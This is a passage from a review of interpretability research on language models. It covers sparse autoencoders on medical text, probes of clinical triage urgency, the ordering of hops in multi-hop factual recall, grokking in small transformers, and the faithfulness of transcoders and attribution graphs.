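An autoencoder trained on all kinds of text may have no feature for a rare disease, even if the model represents that disease, because it has a limited number of features and training favours common patterns. To avoid this, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained sparse autoencoders only on medical text. They used layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models run on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. On this material, their autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more of the variation in activations than general ones did. The autoencoders also had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

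A larger set of medical features could help with cases like the preeclampsia one, where the researchers could trace only the diagnoses they had features for. But the training texts contained the correct answers and, where available, explanations, so they often named the disease. A feature labelled "infectious mononucleosis" might respond only to that name or to the words around it. Studying unnamed diagnoses would require checking whether the feature is also active for a description that doesn't name the disease, such as a teenager with a sore throat, swollen glands and weeks of tiredness.

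Narrow training doesn't guarantee clear features either. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A language model described each feature, then used its own description to predict where the feature would be active. Only 288 of 16,384 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The language model received the text but not the X-rays, so it probably missed some features that respond to images. Adding the clearest features to MAIRA-2's activations changed its reports as intended in only some cases.

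The choice of features also depends partly on chance. Sainsbury and colleagues trained autoencoders on their health-record model from different random starting points, and only 21% of the features recurred. When they predicted deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive care in one dataset, the features did worse than a simple count of the codes in each record (an AUC of 0.836 against 0.864). The model's full activations did better than both, at 0.914, so the autoencoder had lost information that the model had. The model has only 14.5 million parameters, far fewer than Haiku, but the results show that an autoencoder can find medically sensible features and still miss much of the information that helps predict a patient's outcome.

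### Readable urgency and wrong advice

A model can contain medically relevant information and still give bad advice. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In an earlier benchmark, a model underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when it had to choose from fixed options. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 60 patient descriptions to two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 8B. Each model had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department. It answered either by choosing a letter or in its own words.

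The answer format affected accuracy, but not in the same direction for every model. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was right 55% of the time with letters and about 72% in free text. The 12-billion-parameter version did 10 points worse in free text, and Qwen did about 7 points worse, though that difference could be chance. In 14 cases the smaller Gemma model was right only in free text. In all 14, it chose the letter for waiting weeks when the correct advice was to see a doctor within two days. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy to almost 70%, so many of these errors came from the layout of the answers rather than a failure to recognise urgency.

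Probes on activations from the patient's description distinguished emergencies from other cases with an AUC between 0.95 and 1.00 in all three models. The AUC was the same for both answer formats, but it could hardly have differed, because the instructions about letters came after the description and activations at earlier positions can't depend on later text. The more informative result is that the AUC fell at the position where the model chose its letter, to 0.87 in the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 in the larger one and 0.53, close to chance, in Qwen. In each model, three features that responded to medical text in general were active on the description but inactive at this last position.

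Qwen nevertheless chose correctly in 45 of the 60 cases. Information about the patient must have reached its answer, even though the probe found almost no sign of urgency just before it. The probe used a sparse autoencoder at one layer, which failed to reproduce about 34% of that layer's activations, so the information may have been in the missing part. Attention in a later layer could also have brought it in. A doctor who monitored only these features would therefore see almost no sign of urgency when the model chose, whether or not it chose correctly.

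Readable activations also don't offer a dependable way to correct mistakes. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues intervened on features linked to the answer format in the smaller Gemma model, they changed at most 2 of 60 answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of clinical hazards from a model's activations, but a gap of more than 50 percentage points between that detection and the model's output. Only one of four intervention methods corrected more errors than it caused, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the hazards the model had missed. The gap probably overstates how much information the model could have used, because a probe trained on labelled cases can find patterns that don't affect any later layer.

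Finding a diagnosis inside a model is therefore no reason to trust its medical advice. A model might give dangerous advice while its preeclampsia feature is active, or good advice while its known medical features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on interpretability in place of medical experts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that before using such features to monitor a model in practice, researchers would have to calibrate them on new cases, show that they track the risk of underestimating urgency, and then test them on patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

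## Whether the steps run in order, and why known facts are not combined

A model may know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet fail to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A popular explanation is that the model identifies Texas only after the layers that could have supplied its capital have run. This explanation makes sense only if the model performs the hops in order, each in deeper layers than the one before.

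### The hop-aligned hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call this assumption the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis. If $e_1$ is the start entity and $r_i$ is the relation at hop $i$, then

$$e_{i+1} = F_i(e_i, r_i)$$

and a separate group of layers carries out each $F_i$, in order. Early layers turn "Dallas" and "the state containing" into Texas, and later layers turn Texas and "the capital of" into Austin.

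A toy model with ten layers shows how a model could know two facts but fail to combine them. Suppose each fact sits in exactly one layer, and a layer can use its fact only if the fact's subject is already in the residual stream. Layer 8 holds the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and layer 3 holds the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model answers both single-hop questions correctly. When the prompt contains "Texas", layer 3 can add Austin, and when the prompt is a question about which state Dallas is in, layer 8 can add Texas. On the two-hop question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, however, Texas first appears after layer 8, when layer 3 has already run and can no longer add Austin.

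If the first fact is in layer $s$ and the second in layer $t$, the model can combine them only when $s < t$. Suppose the model has ten layers and training put each fact in a random one. The second fact would be deeper in 45 of the 100 possible arrangements, so the model would combine 45% of the pairs of facts it stores. It would complete 12% of three-hop chains and 2% of four-hop chains. Storing a copy of the second fact in a different random layer would raise the two-hop figure to about 63%.

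Real models spread facts over several layers, so these percentages are only an illustration. But the toy model makes predictions that researchers can test on real ones. The bridge should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer, and at a later layer when the model fails than when it succeeds. Copying Texas from the output of layer 8 back to the input of layer 3 should let the model get the answer right.

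### Copying a late result back to an early layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this on six open models from 2023 and 2024. They made 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they dropped, for each model, any prompt it could still answer without the song or the first relation. For example, if a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they didn't use the full prompt for that model.

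They then used Patchscopes, which has a model describe a vector in words, to find the first layer where they could read Lennon at the word "Imagine" and the first where they could read Ono at the end of the prompt. The table gives the averages. Failures are prompts where the model knew both facts but answered wrongly. The last column is explained below.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, failures | Answer, correct answers | Failures repaired |
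|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA-2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62% |

On average, the bridge came before the answer in every model. These averages cover only the prompts where Patchscopes found the entity, which for the bridge was between 41% and 78%. The prediction that the bridge would come later in failures had weaker support. It came later in four of the six models, but mostly by a layer or two, and slightly earlier in the other two.

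Biran and colleagues also looked for the layer at which information about the bridge moved from "Imagine" to the last token. One method was to block attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and see whether the output changed. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answers followed the expected order, with Lennon readable at layer 8.9 on average, the transfer at 10.2 and Ono at 13.5. In the failures, the transfer came at 7.5 but Lennon was readable only at 11.9, as if the transfer had happened too early. This seems to support the timing explanation strongly, but some of the difference may come from the method, because the test for a transfer was looser on failures. Any change in the output counted there, while on correct answers the block had to make the model stop giving the right answer. A looser test will tend to find an earlier layer.

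Their intervention, back-patching, is the repair suggested by the toy model. They save the vector at one layer, rerun the prompt, and insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The model then continues as usual, with more layers left to finish. This doesn't require knowing what the bridge is. As the table shows, back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of failures when applied at the end of the start entity, and 36% to 62% when applied at the last token of the prompt.

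Those numbers overstate what back-patching does, because a repair counted if any choice of two layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such choices and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With that many attempts, the right answer may come up once by luck, especially if it was already among the model's top candidates. A good control would make the same number of attempts with vectors from unrelated prompts. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, since only some choices work and nobody knows in advance which. They expect written reasoning to do far better.

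The repairs also don't show that the model lacked a second hop. In 33% to 65% of the failures, depending on the model, Patchscopes could decode the correct answer at the last token, but the model output something else. In some of these cases, the model may have computed "Yoko Ono" but ranked another word higher. According to Pan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which late layers promoted the bridge so strongly that it outweighed the answer. Yu and colleagues substantially improved results by letting lower layers use information from higher layers at other positions, which resembles back-patching built into the model. The same fix may therefore help with both a timing problem and a competition between words.

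### 21, 42 and 49

Arithmetic is a better test of whether the steps run in order, because each value depends on the one before and a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to an arbitrary calculation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". It correctly answered 49. A person would work out 21, then 42, then 49.

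The J-lens, which reads an activation as words the model is disposed to output, showed the same sequence at the last token. None of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose through the rankings together until about 71% of the way through the layers, then separated. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked the order by activation patching, which replaces activations with ones from another run, and found that each value affected the result at the depth where the lens showed it.

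This is the clearest evidence of ordered steps in a recent large model. But the three numbers rose together before they separated, so 49 was already rising before 21 had reached the top. Recording only the first layer at which each number entered, say, the top thousand words might have shown no clear order. The model could be making a rough estimate of the answer while it works out the exact one.

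A similar order appeared when the model silently evaluated 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, in deeper layers, "seven". Both examples were hand-picked, and Neel Nanda failed to reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen. They also can't show whether the steps run in order when the model combines facts, because a shortcut such as the one from Dallas to Austin can supply the answer before the model has worked out the bridge.

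### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu and colleagues found that, on longer chains of facts, the answer can become readable before the bridge. They took two- to four-hop questions from MQuAKE and kept those for which the model got the whole question and every single fact right. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could read the first bridge at the end of the start entity, and the first at which they could read the answer at the last token. Biran and colleagues used nearly the same test. The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

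| Hops | First bridge, average layer | Answer, average layer | Questions where both were readable | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 116 | 70% |

They call the reversed order layer-order inversion. On average it occurs only at four hops here, and they report none at two. But the last column shows that the answer came first in 37% of individual two-hop questions. In the rest it often came much later, which raises the average. The hop-aligned order therefore describes most two-hop cases, but far from all. GPT-J, the other model they tested, kept the expected order on average even at four hops, with the first bridge at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

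Biran and colleagues' results hint at the same inversion. They also looked for the bridge at the last token, and in three of their six models the answer became readable there before the bridge did. In Llama 3 70B, the answer appeared at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge at 35.2. The hops could still run in order, because the model could do the second hop with information from the position of "Imagine" without Lennon ever being readable at the last token. An inversion is harder to reconcile with that order when the bridge is measured at the start entity's own position, because an answer that the model has computed by layer 4 can't depend on a bridge that it computes in layer 6.

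There is reason for caution about the four-hop result. Patchscopes makes many attempts at every layer, and its output from shallow layers is often close to random, so a common name such as a country may turn up by chance. If the chance were 5% at each layer, 23% of questions would have at least one false hit in the first five layers. To address this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The inversion remained, but the gap between bridge and answer shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one version of this filter and to 0.2 with the other.

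The other reason is that they studied only correct answers and, unlike Biran and colleagues, didn't remove questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing. A long question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers, so a model could guess early from the wording. If the guess was right, the question would count as a case of inversion.

That isn't far from the explanation Liu and colleagues themselves prefer. In their recall-and-extract account, shallow MLP layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once, and deeper attention layers pick out the ones that fit. Retrieval happens "vertically", as a position passes through the layers, and "horizontally", as later positions draw on the words before them. The probability of an answer is then a sum over routes:

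$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\text{routes}} P(\text{route})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{route})$$

One route goes hop by hop, another goes straight from the question to the answer, and there may be more. Researchers see the steps in order when the hop-by-hop route contributes most, but the answer can appear first when the direct route contributes more. Liu and colleagues compare the early answer to an intuition, which can influence the final choice without being part of the reasoning that leads up to it. They also cite an experiment in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop, which a strict sequence can't explain.

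To test whether the early answer matters, they ran the model normally but replaced one activation with its counterpart from a run in which they had added noise to the start entity. A larger drop in the probability of the correct answer meant that the activation had contributed more. In GPT-J, shallow activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the start entity, and increasingly so with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, shallow activations at the last few tokens mattered much less than those at the start entity. This fits the account poorly, because Llama 3 shows the inversion most clearly, with the answer appearing earliest, yet seems to depend least on that early answer. One plausible explanation is that Llama 3 produces a tentative answer early but then relies mostly on something else.

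Liu and colleagues also explain failures differently. When the model knew every fact but answered wrongly, the later entities in the chain were harder to read in shallow layers. In deep layers at the last token, the answer often did not stand out from the bridges. They conclude that the model had retrieved too little, or had failed to pick out what it retrieved. On this view, back-patching helps because it strengthens weak retrieval in the early layers, not because it gives the model time for another hop. The account fits nearly every result so far, but a sum over routes with adjustable weights could fit most results. The account will be more useful once someone can use it to predict which questions will take which route.

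### What a depth reading can show

The dispute depends heavily on the earliest layer at which a method can read a concept, but that layer may be a poor guide to when the model computed it. In the same set of runs, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge with Patchscopes in early layers where it was not yet among the top words of the logit lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have dated the first hop much later. A concept that first becomes readable in a late layer may therefore have been present earlier, in a form the method couldn't read.

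The same caution applies to trained probes. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train probes at each layer to predict which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. They note that a score near the baseline shows only that this probe can't reliably recover the information from this position with this prompt, not that the information is absent. They make no causal claims and don't test the order of hops, so their results can't show which of the accounts here is right.

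Patchscopes can also err in the other direction, because its second run may complete a hop that the original run had not yet made. The layer it identifies also depends on the data. Both teams applied Patchscopes to two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, but Biran and colleagues first found the bridge at layer 8.9 on average, and Liu and colleagues at layer 4.6. A gap of one or two layers between two concepts is much smaller than the difference between these results.

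Interventions are better evidence of the order of steps, because they show when changing a concept still affects the answer. In the swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier than replacing the answer. But those prompts were short, and no one has tried such swaps on the four-hop questions where the steps seem not to run in order.

### How a small transformer learns to combine facts

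If the timing explanation is right, the second fact is sometimes missing from the layers that need it. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied why training might leave it out in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, where they trained small transformers from scratch on invented data. Their main setting had 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to other entities, which gives 40,000 single facts. A two-hop fact joins two of these, as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. Since the data contain no ordinary language, the model can't rely on associations it learned elsewhere.

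The model had eight layers and was trained on every one-hop fact. Its training data also included many of the two-hop facts built from 95% of these facts, but none that used the other 5%. Wang and colleagues could therefore test it on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-hop facts, and on combinations of facts that had appeared only on their own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly by memorising each two-hop fact separately. It got at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts it had practised combining right. With around 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these new combinations rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking. The model never improved at combining facts it had seen only individually, even after two million steps.

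Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the model has to store. Let $N$ be the number of single facts and $\varphi$ the number of two-hop training facts for each of them. Then

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = (1 + \varphi)\,N, \qquad N_{\text{combine}} \leq 2N$$

A model that memorises must store every fact of both kinds. A model that combines needs at most two copies of each single fact, one for the first hop and one for the second. In the experiment above $\varphi$ was 7.2, so memorising takes more than four times as much storage. Training slowly favours the solution that needs less storage, partly through weight decay, which penalises large weights. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay and a higher $\varphi$ both made the jump happen earlier. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more data at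 the same ratio made no difference.

Wang and colleagues then traced the computation on an input of three tokens, one for the start entity and one for each relation. By layer 5, the vector at the first relation holds the bridge, while the vector at the second relation still holds the second relation. The layers above combine the two and look up the answer. To confirm this, they replaced individual activations with those from a run with a different input token and counted how often the answer changed.

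In this experiment, the logit lens showed the bridge at layer 5 throughout the period they studied, including before the jump, when changing that vector had very little effect on the answer. The model started to use the bridge only later. For most of its training, then, this model would have passed a test for a readable bridge while answering from memory, which bears on everything above about reading concepts.

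This explains why the model fails to combine facts it has seen only singly. To answer a single-hop question, it needs the fact only in its lower layers. Training on two-hop questions forces it to store a second copy in the upper layers, but only of the facts used in those questions. The other facts are missing from the upper layers, where the second hop takes place. The toy model had the same problem, except that the position of its facts was a matter of luck.

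### Fine-tuning on invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans's fine-tuning study of invented spouses and birthplaces fits this pattern. Their models scored at chance on trios whose facts they had seen only separately, and Wang and colleagues' model also failed on such facts. Their models also had little practice on other trios compared with Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment. Each trio has two single facts and one two-hop fact, or 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact, while Wang and colleagues used 7.2.

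The pattern could also explain why Llama 3 8B did better when only one of the facts was invented. In the example with Nadia and the programming language Scala, the first hop was invented, but the second, from Scala to Martin Odersky, was a real fact that the model had seen in its original training, perhaps in many forms. If upper layers hold copies only of facts the model has needed to use there, the model should be able to combine these two. The account predicts a worse result when the first hop is real and the second is invented. For example, a model could learn from a single kind of document that Odersky likes a made-up dish, then have to say which dish the creator of Scala likes.

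Ordinary text may give models uneven practice at combining facts. Pan and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues found too few connected facts in natural text to trigger the jump, and that adding artificial two-hop facts helped. Yao and colleagues found that the data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, although training on shorter chains first reduced the amount. Large models also seem to make the jump at different times for different subjects. Any of these findings could help explain why models combine facts so much better through countries than through years. People write about the properties of countries all the time, often in sentences that identify the country indirectly. But nobody has shown that this is the reason, and years differ from countries in other ways.

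### A mismatch between layers

A later study by Ye and colleagues, summarised by Pan and colleagues, examined the two hops separately and found three stages in learning. A model first memorises its training data, then learns to make new combinations of facts it has practised combining, and later, more slowly, begins to combine those facts with ones it has seen only singly. The second hop remained a bottleneck. The new abilities emerged as the model's middle-layer vectors for the same bridge entity, reached from different starting points, moved closer together.

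Zhang and colleagues used the same splits to work out which hop is responsible. They again trained an eight-layer transformer on symbols.

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only singly | Practised | Improves later in training |
| Practised | Seen only singly | Near chance |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near chance |

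Zhang and colleagues investigated why a fact the model has seen only on its own can still serve as a first hop. They replaced the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with the vector for the same entity from a different fact. If Texas comes from Dallas in one prompt and from Houston in another, a model that represents Texas the same way in both should still give the right capital after the swap. Early in training, the swap didn't work. It began to work for practised facts at about the time the model could combine them in new ways, and for the other facts later, when the model also began to succeed on the cases in the second row of the table.

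Zhang and colleagues attribute failures at the second hop to a mismatch between what the upper layers learn and what two-hop questions require. For a single fact, the lower layers have produced the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. For a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge and have to use it to look up the answer. To test this explanation, the researchers tried to predict the final vector from the layer-5 vector with one fixed matrix. The prediction was nearly perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers do little more than convert the answer, but much worse for two-hop questions.

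Zhang and colleagues describe this as the upper layers learning to map rather than to reason. That seems a little too strong, because the same layers handle second hops well for practised facts. They have the ability but lack particular facts in a form they can apply to a bridge. This explanation is close to Wang and colleagues' account of a missing second copy.

Zhang and colleagues tried two repairs that should work under either explanation. First, they trained only layers 5 and above on the neglected facts, using pairs of internal vectors as input instead of tokens. This greatly improved both failing rows, even though the training contained no two-hop questions. They also built a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and the output goes through the model a second time. This makes every fact available to both hops, and the model succeeded on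 all four kinds of question. The result supports the suggestion that looping helps hidden reasoning, at least in a small model.

### Too late or too weak

The accounts agree that a model can know two facts and still not combine them, but they disagree about why. Biran and colleagues argue that the model identifies the bridge entity too late. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers can't use the second fact, so identifying the bridge entity earlier would help only if the entity reached the layers that can use that fact. Liu and colleagues argue that the model retrieves the later facts too weakly and that depth matters less.

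An experiment on failed questions could test whether the model identifies Texas too late or represents it too weakly. A researcher would take the vector for Texas from a prompt that names it, insert it into the failed run at one layer after another at a fixed strength, and then repeat the test with stronger vectors. If timing is the problem, the insertion should stop working beyond a certain depth, however strong the vector. That depth should match the last layers at which the model can look up the capital when the prompt says "Texas". If weakness is the problem, a stronger vector should also work in deeper layers. Back-patching can't distinguish these explanations because it changes both the depth and the content of the vector.

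Finding out whether the early answers in four-hop questions affect the output requires a different test. In Llama 3 8B, the experimenter would wait until the answer is readable at the last token, and then replace the bridge at the start entity with another. If the output changes to fit the new bridge, the early answer was a guess that the model later replaced or confirmed by going through the hops. If the output stays the same, the model reached the answer without the bridge. The questions would first have to pass the deletion test that Biran and colleagues used, because otherwise an unchanged answer might only mean that the question was easy to guess.

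## What a traced circuit does and does not establish

In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which raise the score of "Austin". A reader of the graph could draw any of these conclusions, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it:

1. The replacement model reaches "Austin" through Texas.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku also does so on this prompt.
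3. The path through Texas is the main reason Haiku answers "Austin".
4. Haiku and other models use similar paths on other prompts.
5. Haiku is reasoning, or understands something about geography.

The graph establishes the claim about the replacement model, provided the researchers have labelled its features correctly. The other claims are about the original model, which the graph describes only indirectly. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which a replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original.

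### The right output by a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) warns that a transcoder could match a layer's outputs without computing them the same way. Two sorting programs can likewise return the same list by different methods. Because a transcoder replaces a computation, it can be accurate on its training text and wrong about what the model would do on other inputs. Sparse autoencoders carry less of this risk because they only describe what an activation contains.

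Olah's toy example is a layer that turns every number in a list into its absolute value:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists found these two features for each number. Olah then repeated one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised $p$ as a whole and output $p$:

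$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original layer processes $p$ the same way as any other list. The transcoder memorised $p$ because the sparsity penalty favours having fewer active features. Without the memorised feature, three ordinary features would have to be active on $p$, one for each 1, whereas the memorised feature can produce the whole output alone.

The two mechanisms produce the same output on $p$ but different outputs when someone changes it. Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the memorised feature activates at $3 - 2 = 1$ and gives the correct output. If the first input drops to 0.5, the original layer outputs $(0.5, 1, 1, \dots)$. The memorised feature's activation also drops to 0.5, so on its own it outputs $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, \dots)$. Someone tracing this transcoder would conclude that the second output depends on the first input,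 which is false of the original layer.

The Jacobian, the matrix of responses to small changes, exposes the difference. For the first three numbers, near $p$, it is

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared, though some of the others were still slightly inaccurate. The penalty may not work as well in real models, because features that have large weights but are barely active can distort a transcoder's Jacobian, and part of a real layer's Jacobian is probably interference that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

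Olah calls the note very preliminary. It shows that a transcoder can be accurate but unfaithful, but doesn't estimate how often this happens in Haiku's transcoder. A transcoder must also match the model layer by layer, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. Two sorting programs whose memory contents had to match after every step would probably be using the same method.

### When two steps become one

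A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because a single feature can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that such a transcoder can represent a multi-hop circuit as a set of single-hop ones. This error is especially serious for research on intermediate concepts, because the traced circuit then omits the intermediate step.

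A LessWrong post about the same work describes the experiment. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its true circuit. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

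and the second layer uses these four values to get the answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The answer $i$ is therefore 1 only when both pairs differ. The four values from the first layer play the same role as Texas does in the Dallas prompt.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had become a lookup table in which four first-layer features each responded to a different one of the four inputs whose answer is 1 and wrote that answer directly. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network perfectly, while keeping both steps.

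A single-step circuit really can do this job. For example, these four units give the right answer for every permitted input without computing $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$:

$$i' = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3)$$

| Input $(a, b, c, d)$ | $e + f$ | $g + h$ | Two-step answer $i$ | One-step answer $i'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
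| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 1, 1), not a permitted input | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two circuits give the same answers to all 16 permitted inputs, so those answers can't distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this is a general problem for interpretability, because several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Here, an input outside this set can distinguish the two circuits, as the last row of the table shows, and so can an intervention. If the network is given the first input in the table and $e$ is set to 0 before the second layer runs, the two-step circuit's answer changes from 1 to 0. The one-step circuit's answer stays at 1 because that circuit doesn't use $e$.

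One reader of the post replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers disagreed, noting that repeated addition and the school method of multiplication always give the same result through different calculations. The reader's view is reasonable for most engineering purposes. But a replacement that always gives the right capital in another way would still misrepresent whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

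The sparsity penalty encourages the collapse because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Two vectors of length 1 have a length of about 1.41 when concatenated, so one feature that writes to two layers adds less to the penalty than two features that write to one layer each, whose lengths add up to 2.

The evidence from real models is weaker. On GPT-2, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many features active in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also examined why Gemma 2 2B continues a phrase in a standard software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Inhibiting these features changed "sell" to "selling". The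 researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph, which made the completion look purely memorised. They acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could still be the accurate one, since nobody knows the true circuit.

If this bias also affects Haiku's transcoder, it should remove steps, not invent them. That makes the Texas features in the Dallas graph somewhat more credible. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut in the model, becomes more doubtful, because some of it could be a two-step computation that the transcoder has compressed.

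### Interventions that agree with the graph automatically

Interventions test whether the original model uses the mechanism in the graph. As in the Dallas experiments, the results automatically agree with the graph within the range of layers where the researchers hold activations at their altered values. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns fixed throughout.

Suppose "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature within that range of layers, so the edge between them in the graph is 2. If the experimenters change the activation to −4, the contribution becomes −2, and the input to "Texas" falls by 4. They have only multiplied a new activation by the weight they used to draw the edge, and nothing else in the range can respond.

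Beyond that range, the layers run freely and the graph can be wrong. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect, or a chain of effects in the graph may not exist in the model. If the graph contains a chain from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", the intervention automatically produces the fall in "Texas". The test is whether "say Austin" weakens and, above all, whether the answer changes, since such artefacts of the intervention don't affect the answer.

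Changing the model's answer by intervening on a circuit is still only a coarse check of that circuit. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter a whole group of features at once, try several ranges of layers, and use the range with the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero because removing them makes too little difference. They suspect their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms.

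Ameisen and colleagues' work on addition shows the risk of reading too much into a particular answer. To compute 36 + 59, Haiku uses some features for the final digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By that logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

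They also tested their graphs on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring the effect on later features. The ranking of these effects agreed fairly well with the ranking in the graphs, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. For features only a layer or two apart, some of that agreement is automatic.

In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). They then diverged more with every layer, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. This is a serious limit for multi-hop questions, because the hops can lie many layers apart.

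### Whether the features are the model's own units

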